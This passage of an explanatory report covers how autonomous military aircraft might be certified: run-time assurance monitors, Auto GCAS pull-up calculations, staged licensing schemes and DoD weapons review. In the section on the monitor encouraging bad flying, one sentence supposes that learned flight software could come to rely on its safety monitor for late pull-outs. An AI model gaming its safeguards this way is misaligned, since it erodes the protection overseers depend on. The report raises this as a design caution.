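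One prototype crash is weak evidence of how often conventional software fails, and prototypes fly before all the evidence has been gathered. The Air Force says it took this risk deliberately. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees its fighter programmes, told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". The risk was reasonable over an empty desert. Whether the response validates the approach depends on whether the fix addressed whatever let the error through, as well as the error itself.

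The YFQ-42A was flying again by 21 May, after General Atomics had changed the software and technical authorities had endorsed the change. The Air Force ordered both types into production ten weeks after the crash (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). By December a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

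A certification team that checked only the neural networks would have missed this fault. Engineers already know how to test for it. They can load a simulated aircraft differently from what the autopilot assumes, move the weight backwards a little at a time, and see when the autopilot loses control.

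## Limiting what an unproven component can do in flight

The draft standard for learned components only goes up to design assurance level C, but software that could fly an aircraft into the ground belongs at level A. Engineers can partly get around this by leaving the learned component unproven and surrounding it with simpler equipment that takes control before the aircraft reaches a dangerous state. This is called run-time assurance because the protection works while the software is running.

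Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the "simplex architecture" that control engineers proposed in 1998. The Boeing 777 uses a similar design. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a second one based on the older 747's control laws, and the second controller keeps the aircraft inside the simpler design's envelope.

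### Trusted parts around an untrusted one

ASTM International covers the method in its standard F3269, written mainly for uncrewed aircraft. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), calls any component that has not gone through accepted aerospace assurance a "complex function". Examples include a neural network or a car part whose source code is unavailable. The complex function normally controls the aircraft.

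A safety monitor continuously compares the aircraft's behaviour with set limits. If the aircraft gets too close to one, the monitor signals a switch to replace the complex function's commands with those of a recovery function. The recovery function might level the wings and climb, or fly to a safe landing point. Once the danger is over, the monitor can return control to the complex function. A fourth trusted part, the input manager, checks sensor data before the others use it. It would reject a compass reading of 400 degrees, for example.

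Only the trusted parts need full certification, because they determine what happens after the complex function goes wrong. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, these parts need the same assurance level as the complex function would have needed by itself. If that function's failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all meet level A. Certification is therefore as rigorous as before, but it applies to components that engineers can specify. A rule such as "pull up at 5 g below this height" is easy to write and test.

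Limiting the complex function in this way also reduces the testing needed. Suppose the function heads for the ground once in 1,000 flight hours, and the trusted parts fail to recover the aircraft once in 10,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the aircraft hits the ground about once in 10 million hours. Testers would need about 30 million hours without a crash to show that directly. To show the two rates separately, they need roughly 3,000 hours in which the function never heads for the ground and 30,000 successful recoveries, most of which they could simulate. However, the two rates can't simply be multiplied if one fault can cause both failures, such as a bad altimeter that misleads both the complex function and the monitor.

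ASTM also wants developers to be able to upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. It warns them not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for designing the complex function properly.

The protection has a boundary, which designers must calculate. They work out the conditions in which some monitor can detect trouble, *D*ₘ, and those in which some recovery function can deal with it, *D*ᵣ. The aircraft is protected only where both hold:

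protected conditions = *D*ₘ ∩ *D*ᵣ

If a ground-collision monitor has terrain maps only for California, it cannot protect the aircraft beyond the state line, however good the recovery manoeuvre is. Designers then have to extend the map coverage or keep the aircraft inside California.

### Pulling out of a dive

ASTM's first worked example is ground-collision avoidance. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, or about 390 knots, and the recovery function is a wings-level pull-up at 5 g. The monitor has to trigger the pull-up early enough for the aircraft to avoid the ground.

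During the pull-up, the wings produce a force *n* times the aircraft's weight. Supporting the aircraft uses up one of those multiples, and the remaining *n* − 1 bend its path into an approximate circle of radius *r*:

*r* = *v*² / (*g*(*n* − 1)) = 200² / (9.81 × 4) ≈ 1,020 m

Turning from a 30-degree dive to level flight on that circle costs this much height:

*r*(1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 m

The circle is a slight simplification. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more exact pitch equation for an F-16, which gives 134 metres.

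The pull-up also cannot begin at once. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of two editions, includes the 2017 wording, which separates the delay in processing sensor data, the delay in deciding, and the delay before the recovery function starts to move the aircraft. In this dive, the aircraft loses 100 metres of height every second. If the delays total one second and the safety buffer is 50 metres, the monitor must act at 287 metres (137 for the pull-up + 100 + 50), when the aircraft is less than three seconds from the ground.

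The height changes a great deal with the conditions:

| Speed | Dive angle | Pull-up | Height lost in pull-up | Height lost in 1 s delay | Monitor must act at, with 50 m buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s | 30° | 5 g | 137 m | 100 m | 287 m |
| 200 m/s | 60° | 5 g | 510 m | 173 m | 733 m |
| 300 m/s | 30° | 5 g | 307 m | 150 m | 507 m |
| 200 m/s | 30° | 3 g | 273 m | 100 m | 423 m |

The last row shows why the monitor needs an accurate model of the aircraft. If it assumes a 5 g pull-up, it will wait until 287 metres. An aircraft that can manage only 3 g, because of damage or a heavier load than the software assumes, needs 373 metres even without a buffer, so it will crash even though the monitor worked as designed.

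### Missed hazards and needless interruptions

The buffer has to absorb errors in the measured height. Suppose these errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 metres. An error is less likely to exceed a larger buffer, but the monitor will then interrupt more pull-outs that a pilot or the mission software had planned.

| Buffer | Monitor acts at | Chance that the error exceeds the buffer | Interrupts planned 5 g pull-outs that would level off below |
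|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 237 m | 50% | 100 m |
| 25 m | 262 m | 16% | 125 m |
| 50 m | 287 m | 2.3% | 150 m |
| 75 m | 312 m | 0.13% | 175 m |
| 100 m | 337 m | 0.003% | 200 m |

For example, a pilot who intends to level off at 120 metres must be pulling 5 g by 257 metres. With a 50-metre buffer, the monitor takes over at 287 metres, even though nothing is wrong. With no buffer, it would not interrupt this pilot, but it would act too late in half of the real emergencies.

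If the sensor error doubled to 50 metres, the designer would need a 100-metre buffer to keep the 2.3 percent figure. Cutting the system's delay by half a second saves 50 metres, which the designer can use for a larger buffer, fewer interruptions or some of each. No reasonable buffer protects against a tall mast that is missing from the map.

ASTM tells designers to define an acceptable rate of false alarms in the specification, but does not set one itself. The 2017 edition of its standard warned that false alarms undermine users' confidence. In an uncrewed aircraft, they would also break off attacks and landings that were going well.

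### Auto GCAS in service

The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16s since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, Auto GCAS rolls the aircraft upright, pulls 5 g and returns control to the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an official Air Force account, lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that caused accidents or spoiled missions would be worse than none.

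By late 2010, the Air Force had flown 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, they rule out a failure rate above about 0.18 percent with 95 percent confidence.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the manufacturer's higher count of 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated those totals this month when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force once predicted that Auto GCAS would save 10 lives over the F-16 fleet's remaining service.

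Some of these saves are persuasive. Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. The instructor could only shout over the radio, and the aircraft recovered by itself. Air Force Magazine reported that in the first save, the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack just over 500 feet above the ground.

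The totals are less informative about how often the system works, because they count only successes and leave out needless activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed the programme in 2003, had found a similar gap in an earlier accident study, which "did not have denominators". He added the flying hours and found that most deaths in fighters came from pilots who reacted too slowly or were incapacitated.

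Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, gives a baseline of 34 Air Force F-16s flown into the ground between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 a year. Auto GCAS made twelve saves in about 12 years, or about one a year, but the two rates are hard to compare because part of the fleet did not have the system at first. AFRL claims the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes, but that figure is not a result from service.

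The services evidently trust it. F-35s began receiving it in 2019, and Aviation Week reported in September that the Navy would fit it to two more types of aircraft.

ASTM's account of ground-collision avoidance treats the pilot as the unproven component. ASTM notes that a licence is evidence of competence but does not fully address some of the ways people fail, such as disorientation. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) would do the same job if software were flying the aircraft. But the F-16's pilot can override the system, and also handles every danger other than the ground.

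### Hazards nobody wrote down

A monitor protects only against the hazards its designers specified. Singletary and colleagues saw this in September 2024, when they tested a monitor called Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that AI software has flown. A human pilot flew these tests and tried to break limits on height, position and g-force.

Guardrails blends commands instead of switching between them:

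command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

The value of *λ* is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises to 1 at the limit. When *λ* is 0.5, a pilot command of 0 g and a backup command of 2 g combine into a command of 1 g. The aim is to avoid a sudden change of control and let the pilot fly close to a limit.

Guardrails passed all 14 test points over five flights despite two faults near the height floor. It intervened earlier than necessary, and the aircraft bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against the limit. Reducing the pilot's authority further would have damped the bobbing, but the team had prioritized keeping that authority.

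In some tests, the aircraft also lost speed rapidly. Guardrails did not prevent this because it had no limit on pitch or on the angle at which the wings meet the air, and its model of the aircraft left out changes in airspeed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding such limits, which they could do because the problem appeared at a safe height with a pilot on board.

A monitor also depends on the flight controls that carry out its recovery commands. If an autopilot has the wrong value for the aircraft's centre of gravity, as the YFQ-42A's did, it may mishandle a pull-up as it mishandled the take-off. Run-time assurance can contain the mission autonomy, but the flight autonomy that carries out the recovery still needs conventional assurance.

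### When the recovery is dangerous

A 5 g pull-up is a sensible response for a lone aircraft above a hillside, but in close formation it could cause a collision. The aircraft accelerates away from its old path at 4 × 9.81, or about 39 metres per second squared, so after one second of full pull it has moved about 20 metres, far enough to hit an aircraft flying 20 metres above it.

In combat, an aircraft may fly low to hide from enemy radar behind a ridge, and pulling up would expose it. An enemy who could falsify GPS signals might even make it pull up, unless the input manager detected that the signals disagreed with the other sensors.

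The Air Force requires Auto GCAS to allow close formation, air combat and low-level attack, which it does mainly by waiting until the last moment to take control. If it takes control wrongly, the pilot can override it. A collaborative combat aircraft has no pilot on board to do this, and a remote operator may have less than three seconds to react. Somebody must therefore decide before the flight when the aircraft should risk hitting the ground to avoid a missile or a wingman.

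Extra monitors protect against more hazards but can conflict. A ground monitor may call for a climb when a traffic monitor calls for a descent. Even limits that seem compatible interact. The VISTA tests capped the pull at 4 g to protect the pilot, and in the dive example, that cap would add about 45 metres to the height needed to pull out. ASTM requires an arbitrator that chooses between conflicting recommendations, and a priority scheme for choosing among recovery functions, which might favour the one with the lowest risk.

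Setting these priorities is a policy decision. NASA's research on coordinating several monitors led to the ASTM standard. The agency developed rules, which it called a "moral compass", for when safety outranks the mission and when human life outranks the aircraft. A military service would need its own version for combat, where abandoning the mission may lead to deaths elsewhere.

### Safe flights that achieve nothing

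In one outcome ASTM describes, the recovery function takes over and never gives control back because the complex function keeps issuing unsafe commands. This keeps the aircraft safe but ends the mission.

Accident records would not show this kind of failure. If the mission software misjudges one attack run in five and the monitor recovers the aircraft every time, the aircraft will have a perfect safety record despite the failed attacks. Test teams therefore need to count interventions as well as crashes. ASTM's 2017 edition suggested treating repeated recoveries in one mission as a sign that the complex function was performing improperly.

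The monitor can also encourage bad flying. An F-35 tester quoted by AFRL warned that pilots "cannot use Auto GCAS as a crutch". Software that learned by trial and error with the monitor switched on might also learn to rely on it, since late pull-outs would never end in a crash. Developers could prevent this by penalising every rescue during training.

### Who checks the monitor

If officials accept an unproven component because a monitor supervises it, they need a reason to trust the monitor. A second monitor would need the same justification. The usual solution is to make the trusted parts small enough for engineers to prove mathematically that they work. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) recommends such formal methods for the architecture, but acknowledges that the learned component inside may still behave unexpectedly.

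Such a proof starts by defining *S*, the set of states (combinations of height, speed, dive angle and so on) from which the recovery function can still save the aircraft. In each cycle, the monitor calculates whether the aircraft will still be in *S* at the next cycle, whatever the complex function commands in between. If it will, the complex function keeps control; otherwise, the switch hands control to the recovery function immediately, while the aircraft is still in *S*.

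The aircraft starts in *S*. If it is in *S* at one cycle, it will be in *S* at the next, because either the monitor has just confirmed this or the recovery function is flying and keeps it there. By induction, the aircraft never leaves *S*. The argument does not depend on how the complex function works, so a neural network is no harder to contain than a simple autopilot. The monitor does need a small extra margin. At 20 cycles a second, the diving aircraft descends 5 metres per cycle, so the monitor has to act at least 5 metres higher.

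Engineers still have to show that *S* describes the real aircraft. Singletary and colleagues also had a mathematical guarantee, but it applied to a simplified model in which the g-force could never overshoot the command. In flight, the g-force exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the real controls were more complicated than the model. The team could add a margin or use a more detailed model, which would be harder to analyse.

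*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a second approach, which relies less on proofs completed before take-off and assumes nothing about the backup controller. The aircraft calculates safe trajectories as it flies and can always revert to the latest one. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a related scheme in which the main controller can leave the region that the backup is known to protect if it first shows that doing so is safe. Both approaches could allow bolder flying, but more of the evidence would be produced only during the flight, when no airworthiness official could review it.

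Formal proof also becomes less useful as the monitor grows. A ground-collision monitor needs a few measurements, a map and some geometry. For the helicopter landing in an unprepared zone, a small monitor could check the wind, the power margin and the slope. It could also use a laser scanner to reject any zone containing an object taller than 30 centimetres, but it would then reject tumbleweeds as well as bushes. To tell them apart, the monitor would probably need a neural network, and engineers would again have to certify a learned component.

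## Granting permission in stages

When only a neural network can tell a bush from a tumbleweed, a simple monitor can't protect a helicopter from the bush. An airworthiness authority can still allow the helicopter to land where there are no bushes. Similarly, a new Navy pilot qualifies as second pilot long before taking command of an aircraft. Three schemes extend this idea to autonomous systems: evidence-based licensure, task-based certification and dynamic certification. Each begins with a narrow permission and widens it as evidence accumulates.

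### Evidence-based licensure

Tate and colleagues proposed evidence-based licensure because they doubted that ordinary developmental and operational testing could show an autonomous system to be safe and effective. Officials approving a conventional machine need to know that it will carry out commands faithfully. An autonomous machine must also decide well what to do, sometimes in situations that its testers never saw.

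A licence would permit a particular system to carry out stated missions in stated environments, under a stated concept of operations (a description of how people will use the system). It would not cover anything outside those limits, just as a car licence does not cover motorcycles. The licence would mean that the authority had enough assurance for the purpose, not that anybody had proved the system dependable beyond doubt.

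Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, suggests certifying only those combinations of human and machine that work together dependably. A drone might also get a licence to fly under close remote control before it gets one to choose its own routes. Tate and colleagues hope that success in the easier mode will add to confidence in the harder one. It should mostly add to confidence in the airframe, sensors and radio, because the remote operator makes the decisions in the easier mode.

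The evidence could include mathematical proofs about the design, test results, comparisons with a normative oracle (a model of good behaviour), earlier certification of related claims, and the system's record in similar conditions. The developer's track record might count too.

Tate also wants testers to measure how the system reaches its decisions. If a drone hits a tree, its sensors may have missed the tree, or its software may have misclassified it, treated trees as passable, planned a bad path, or accepted the collision to avoid something worse. Each fault needs a different repair, and a tester who records only the collision cannot tell them apart. Tate argues that certifiers could trust a system in untested situations if it consistently acted for the right reasons. That is harder to establish for a neural network, because testers cannot easily find out what in a picture led it to label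 an object as a tree.

The authority would widen a licence when new evidence, including data from operations, supported the change. If monitoring showed the system's decisions moving away from the oracle's, the authority could recall the system. A system that learned in service might qualify only for a narrower licence than before. Its operators might then be able to reset it to the version they first received.

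Tate points to existing bodies, such as the Joint Weapon and Laser Safety Working Group, that already work much like certifiers and could decide when to grant permission. Their reviews are not well integrated with development or other testing, and Tate expects integrating them to be a major organisational challenge. A weapons safety board would presumably also need new members before it could judge whether a drone could perform reconnaissance well.

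### Building an assurance case

Each licence would rest on a set of assurance cases, which Tate and colleagues call dependability cases. An assurance case consists of a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The Department of Defense recommends the same method in its guidebook. Engineers divide a broad claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. They also list "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence.

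Suppose a small reconnaissance drone plans its own routes, and its developer makes this claim: by day, over flat open ground and in winds under 15 knots, the drone will not hit anything. The case might look like this, with invented figures:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Every planned route stays at least 50 metres from any obstacle | Analysis of the route-planning code, and a survey of the area | Somebody has put up a mast since the survey |
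| By its own estimate of position, the drone stays within 10 metres of its route | Logs from 299 test flights with no larger error | The flights took place in steady winds, without gusts |
| That estimate is correct to within 5 metres | Independent tracking from the ground on the same flights | An enemy is interfering with satellite navigation |
| The drone leaves the area before the wind reaches 15 knots | Tests in slowly rising winds | The wind sensor reads low |

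Together, these claims imply that the drone stays at least 35 metres from any obstacle. At worst, it is 10 metres off its route by its own estimate, and that estimate is wrong by another 5 metres. The drone is therefore at most 15 metres from its route, and the nearest obstacle is at least 50 metres from the route. The claim about leaving early matters because testers measured these errors only in light winds.

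An official who received the same test reports without the argument might not notice that the navigation results depend on the wind sensor. With the argument, the official can also see which evidence to question. For example, the evidence for the 10-metre figure is weak if all the flights took place on calm mornings.

Confidence in the whole case is difficult to judge. With 299 clean flights for a claim, testers can rule out a failure rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence. If all four claims passed this test, at least one could still fail on up to 4 percent of flights. Each test also has up to a 5 percent chance of passing a claim that fails more than 1 percent of the time, so confidence in all four results could be as low as 80 percent. To raise it to 95 percent, testers would need 437 clean flights for each claim.

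A drone that strays 20 metres from its route still misses everything, so the 4 percent is not a crash rate. The calculation also leaves out the analysis of the planning code, and the official has no formula for converting that analysis into an equivalent number of test flights. The Department acknowledges that overall confidence is hard to assess when a case includes uncertainties and subjective judgments.

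### From light winds to general use

Tate and colleagues imagine a drone whose greatest difficulty is the weather. High winds push it off its path and make its estimates of airspeed and ground speed less accurate, which could cause collisions near trees, buildings or utility poles. They would license it first for light winds over flat terrain, then for heavier winds or obstructed terrain, but not both at once, and finally for general operations.

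The assurance case helps to explain this order. Suppose strong winds increase the largest error from 15 metres to 33, and that routes between buildings can stay only 20 metres from the nearest wall:

| Licence | Largest error | Distance from route to obstacles | Margin | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light winds, flat ground | 15 m | 50 m | 35 m | The case above |
| Strong winds, flat ground | 33 m | 50 m | 17 m | Flights in strong and gusty winds |
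| Light winds, obstacles | 15 m | 20 m | 5 m | Flights near obstacles, and a more detailed survey |
| General use | 33 m | 20 m | None (13 m short) | A design that holds its course better, then flights in strong winds among obstacles |

A drone that held the first three licences still could not fly safely between buildings in a strong wind. Over open ground it has room for the larger error that strong wind causes, and in light winds it can manage with less room. Buildings also make the wind gusty, so the error between them may be even larger than the table suggests, and testers would have to measure it again there.

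Tate and colleagues would let a service field a system as soon as its licence covered enough to be useful. They imagine a surveillance aircraft intended for all weathers, day and night, that is first licensed only for daytime imaging in fair weather and light winds. A desert base might be able to use it on most days, but a ship in the North Atlantic might hardly ever launch it.

### What evidence can exist at each stage

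Defence programmes often describe their progress in technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that originated at NASA. Level 1 means that researchers have observed the basic principles, and level 9 means that the finished system has worked on real missions. The scale measures the maturity of a technology and does not grant permission to use it, but it does indicate what evidence an authority can expect to see:

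| Level | What the developer has shown | Evidence that can exist | What the drone might be allowed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The idea works on paper, then in early experiments | Draft claims, mathematical models | Nothing yet |
| 4–5 | The parts work together in a laboratory, then in realistic conditions | Code analysis, simulation, bench tests of sensors | Nothing beyond controlled experiments |
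| 6–7 | A prototype works in realistic conditions, then in operational ones | Test flights with independent tracking | Test flights under a temporary clearance |
| 8 | The finished drone has passed its tests | A complete assurance case for narrow conditions | Missions in light winds over flat ground |
| 9 | The drone has worked on real missions | Service records | Missions in strong winds or among obstacles, then general use, after further tests |

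A drone has no service record until somebody permits it to enter service, so its first licence has to be narrow enough to justify with tests and analysis alone.

A drone can also be at several levels at once. It might be at level 9 for light winds over flat ground but at level 6 for strong winds among buildings. If a programme reported only the higher number, a commander could easily assume the drone was mature in both conditions.

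### Certifying one task at a time

Under task-based certification, testers check whether a system can perform a task needed for its mission, instead of passing or failing it on each written requirement. The Department of Defense says they should break a complicated task into subtasks and build realistic scenarios with different environments, threats and unexpected events. They then measure things such as accuracy, time to completion and safety, and adjust the system and the scenarios before testing again.

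A system would receive certificates in stages, much as a pilot gains qualifications. A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) might first receive certificates for take-off and landing, then for holding formation, and later for leaving the formation to investigate a radar contact. A squadron could use it for the simpler tasks in the meantime. Testers would withhold the certificate for each task until they had evidence that the aircraft could be trusted with it. The Department also regards this as an ethical safeguard.

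The guidebook does not specify who issues a certificate or give a procedure for withdrawing one. It recommends that standards evolve with the technology and the test methods. That makes sense for a young field, but two aircraft certified for the same task in different years may then have met different standards, so each certificate should record which standard applied.

The comparison with pilots is also inexact. A pilot who has qualified in formation flying and in refuelling can work out when to leave the formation for the tanker. Certifying an aircraft for both tasks provides no evidence that it can change from one to the other, unless testers treated that change as a task too. Ten certified tasks allow 90 possible changes from one to another, and although many will never matter, somebody has to decide which ones do.

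### Dynamic certification

In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose granting permission as a list of pairs, each with a use and a context. Delivering parcels in a suburb would be one pair, and delivering them in a city another. Designers and regulators would revise the list as they learned more. They could also revise the design, which conventional certification usually treats as settled.

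Testing has three stages. In early-phase testing, designers check in a laboratory or another controlled setting that the system's modules work together as intended, and they build a mathematical model of how the system should behave. In transitional testing, the system operates in the real world under close control, and testers deliberately put it into difficult situations to find out where it fails. In confirmatory testing, the system operates with no restrictions beyond those in its certificate, although people monitor it closely at first. Users often discover at this stage that the system does what its designers intended but not what the users wanted.

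The stages correspond roughly to readiness levels 1 to 5, 6 to 7, and 8 to 9. But a project can also move backward, and an unexpected result in confirmatory testing may send it back to the model.

Bakirtzis and colleagues compare granting permission in stages to the way the US Food and Drug Administration first approves a drug for limited uses and extends the approval as studies and monitoring support it. They acknowledge that regulators could not apply the drug procedures directly to software. A drug's formula stays the same from one trial to the next, whereas developers keep changing software. In war, an enemy would also look for contexts in which the aircraft fails.

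Their worked example is a delivery drone that shares an area with a delivery robot on the ground. If the drone loses its radio link, it must land where it is, and it might land on the robot. The model treats the area as a grid of road intersections. At each step the drone loses its link with probability *p*₁, and once on the ground it regains the link with probability *p*₂. A program then finds the flying policy with the best chance of satisfying this requirement:

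¬Crash U Goal

The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the drone must eventually reach its goal without crashing first, which rules out staying safely on the ground forever.

The designers first assume that *p*₁ and *p*₂ are equal, since both depend on signal strength. On that assumption, the drone succeeds on at least about 93 percent of missions in the model. If later tests show that the two probabilities differ, the designers return to early-phase testing and recalculate with both values. They might then permit only contexts in which *p*₁ is no more than 0.15. A suburb could qualify while a city did not, because concrete buildings weaken the signal. To make the city qualify, the designers could fit a better radio, put up more signal towers or let the drone land on rooftops. If it can land on rooftops, the drone can avoid the robot whatever the values of *p*₁ and *p*₂, but it may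 wait there for a very long time, so the designers would have to add its battery to the model.

The numerical limit is better than a vague word like "suburb" because testers can measure it. By the formula for clean trials, 19 steps in a row without a lost link would show with 95 percent confidence that *p*₁ was below 0.15 in that place. But the limit is loose. Over ten steps, a drone at the limit has about an 80 percent chance of losing its link at least once. That is tolerable in the model because most forced landings miss the robot, but it would not be for a reconnaissance drone over enemy territory, so a military authority would have to work out a limit from its own mission.

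### How the three schemes compare

| | Evidence-based licensure | Task-based certification | Dynamic certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority permits | Stated missions in stated environments, sometimes with particular operators | One task at a time | Pairs of use and context |
| Main evidence | Assurance cases that draw on proofs, tests and service records | Measured performance in realistic scenarios | A mathematical model that designers correct as tests proceed |
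| Who decides | A certifying authority, perhaps an existing safety body | Not specified | Designers and regulators, with no particular office named |
| How permission widens | Better performance, or the discovery of conditions in which the system is already dependable | More certificates | More pairs |
| How it narrows or ends | Recall, or a narrower licence after retesting | Testers withhold certificates, but there is no procedure for withdrawing them | Regulators remove pairs, or the project returns to an earlier stage |

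A service could sensibly combine the schemes by defining the permission by task, justifying it with an assurance case and revising the permitted contexts as results came in. Task-based certification would probably be the easiest to introduce, since commanders already qualify people that way. Without an assurance case, though, a certificate gives a commander little help in judging conditions that the scenarios left out.

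### Where staged permission can fail

Tate and colleagues would like authorities to license modules separately and then combine the licences, which would save a great deal of retesting. They admit that even safety research, the most advanced part of the field, offers little on how to do this. If a drone's camera is licensed to detect power lines from 60 metres away, and its route planner is licensed to steer around any obstacle reported at 80 metres or more, the drone could fly into a power line with both modules working as licensed, because the camera might not report the line until it is closer than 80 metres.

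An assurance case for the whole drone should expose this mistake, because someone would have to claim that the camera detects obstacles early enough for the planner to avoid them. But if the modules come from different companies, as the YFQ-42A's autopilot and mission software do, that claim may belong to neither supplier. The authority would need to make one organisation responsible for it.

The schemes also depend on people's opinions more than their metrics suggest. The Department of Defense acknowledges some subjectivity in scoring tasks that involve complex decisions. Suppose a drone photographs nine of its ten targets and turns back before the tenth because the wind is rising. One examiner may call that prudent and another a failed mission. To identify the first version good enough to field, Tate and colleagues expect developers, testers and users to "know when they see it", but all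 of them may be under pressure to field something. A commanding officer who qualifies a pilot also makes a subjective judgment, but then has to rely on that pilot. Giving a vote to the crews who will fly beside the aircraft might help.

The hardest problem is that conditions change during a flight. Suppose the reconnaissance drone flies at 40 knots and is 10 nautical miles from base when the wind picks up. Against a 10-knot headwind it would get home in 20 minutes, but against a 25-knot headwind it needs 40. If it has 30 minutes of battery left, it will not get home, even though it turned back as its licence required. An authority that licenses a drone for light winds therefore also needs evidence about how it gets home in strong ones. The authority could also add a margin, for example by forbidding launches when the forecast wind is above 10 knots.

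An enemy can deliberately change the conditions in which an aircraft operates. Tate lists jamming, false signals, hacking and physical threats as ways to make an autonomous system undependable, and notes that a complex environment can have similar effects without any enemy. If an authority licensed a combat aircraft only for places without jamming, an enemy could put it outside the terms of its licence by switching on a jammer.

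### Who signs when the aircraft is armed

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to the reconnaissance drone. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same group must approve it before fielding, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the one for Research and Engineering.

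Whether a CCA needs this review depends on who selects its targets. If a pilot orders it to attack a particular flight of enemy aircraft, it acts as a semi-autonomous weapon, and weapons designed to work only that way are exempt. If the pilot tells it to attack any aircraft of a certain model, the CCA is selecting the targets itself, because the directive does not count a type of aircraft as a specific target group. The directive also exempts some defensive weapons under an operator's supervision, including those that protect uncrewed vehicles by engaging equipment rather than people.

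The 2023 text requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define a level or require a person to approve each attack. Before development, the officials check that the weapon will confine its attacks to the time and area the commander intended and, if it cannot, will stop or ask an operator. Before fielding, they check that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including enemy action, that operators have adequate training, and that lawyers have reviewed it. They also check that someone will monitor changes in how and where the service uses it. Under the directive, minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", so a weapon cannot comply simply by doing nothing.

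This review partly resembles a staged licence, because the officials must repeat it if a new version differs so much in its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures that it falls outside the earlier approval. Each new version is compared with the one they approved, so a long series of small changes should eventually trigger a new review if somebody keeps track of the total.

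There is little public evidence of how well the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the provision that lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the review in cases of urgent military need. It also cited a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that, after the 2023 update, the Pentagon did not disclose whether any reviews had taken place.

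The rules may also be changing. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense about the risks of a rapid revision, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect people if the new text compressed testing or limited commanders' judgment over the use of force. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that is meant to keep people in charge of lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. A programme that begins now needs to check which version of the directive applies.

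An armed autonomous CCA would need a flight clearance from its service's engineers, approval of the weapon from the senior officials under the directive, and orders from a commander. Neither the engineers nor the senior officials are responsible for deciding whether the software is as competent as a qualified aircraft commander. A licensing authority could make that decision.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

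When a pilot makes a bad decision, investigators know whose decision it was. For autonomous weapons, a Department of Defense directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates them to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Combatant commanders must use them in ways consistent with their design, testing, certification and approval. Under the Department's ethical principles, its personnel also remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. The directive does not explain how to divide the blame if all of these people did their jobs and the aircraft still attacked the wrong target.

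A licence with an assurance case would at least give investigators a starting point, even for an unarmed aircraft. Suppose the reconnaissance drone, licensed only for light winds over flat ground, hits a radio mast. If the wind was already 25 knots at take-off, the commander who launched the drone broke the terms of the licence. If the wind sensor read low, investigators would look into its manufacturer and the people who maintained it. If the mast was missing from the survey, they would ask why the authority had accepted that survey as evidence.

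A drone may also crash even though everybody kept to the licence and the evidence was sound. The authority judged only that the risk of a crash was acceptable, and across enough flights it should expect some losses. The official who signed the licence would then have to answer for accepting that risk, much as the officials who sign a flight clearance do now. After a pilot's mistake, a commanding officer can withdraw that pilot's qualification, but the official would have to decide whether to ground every drone with the same software.

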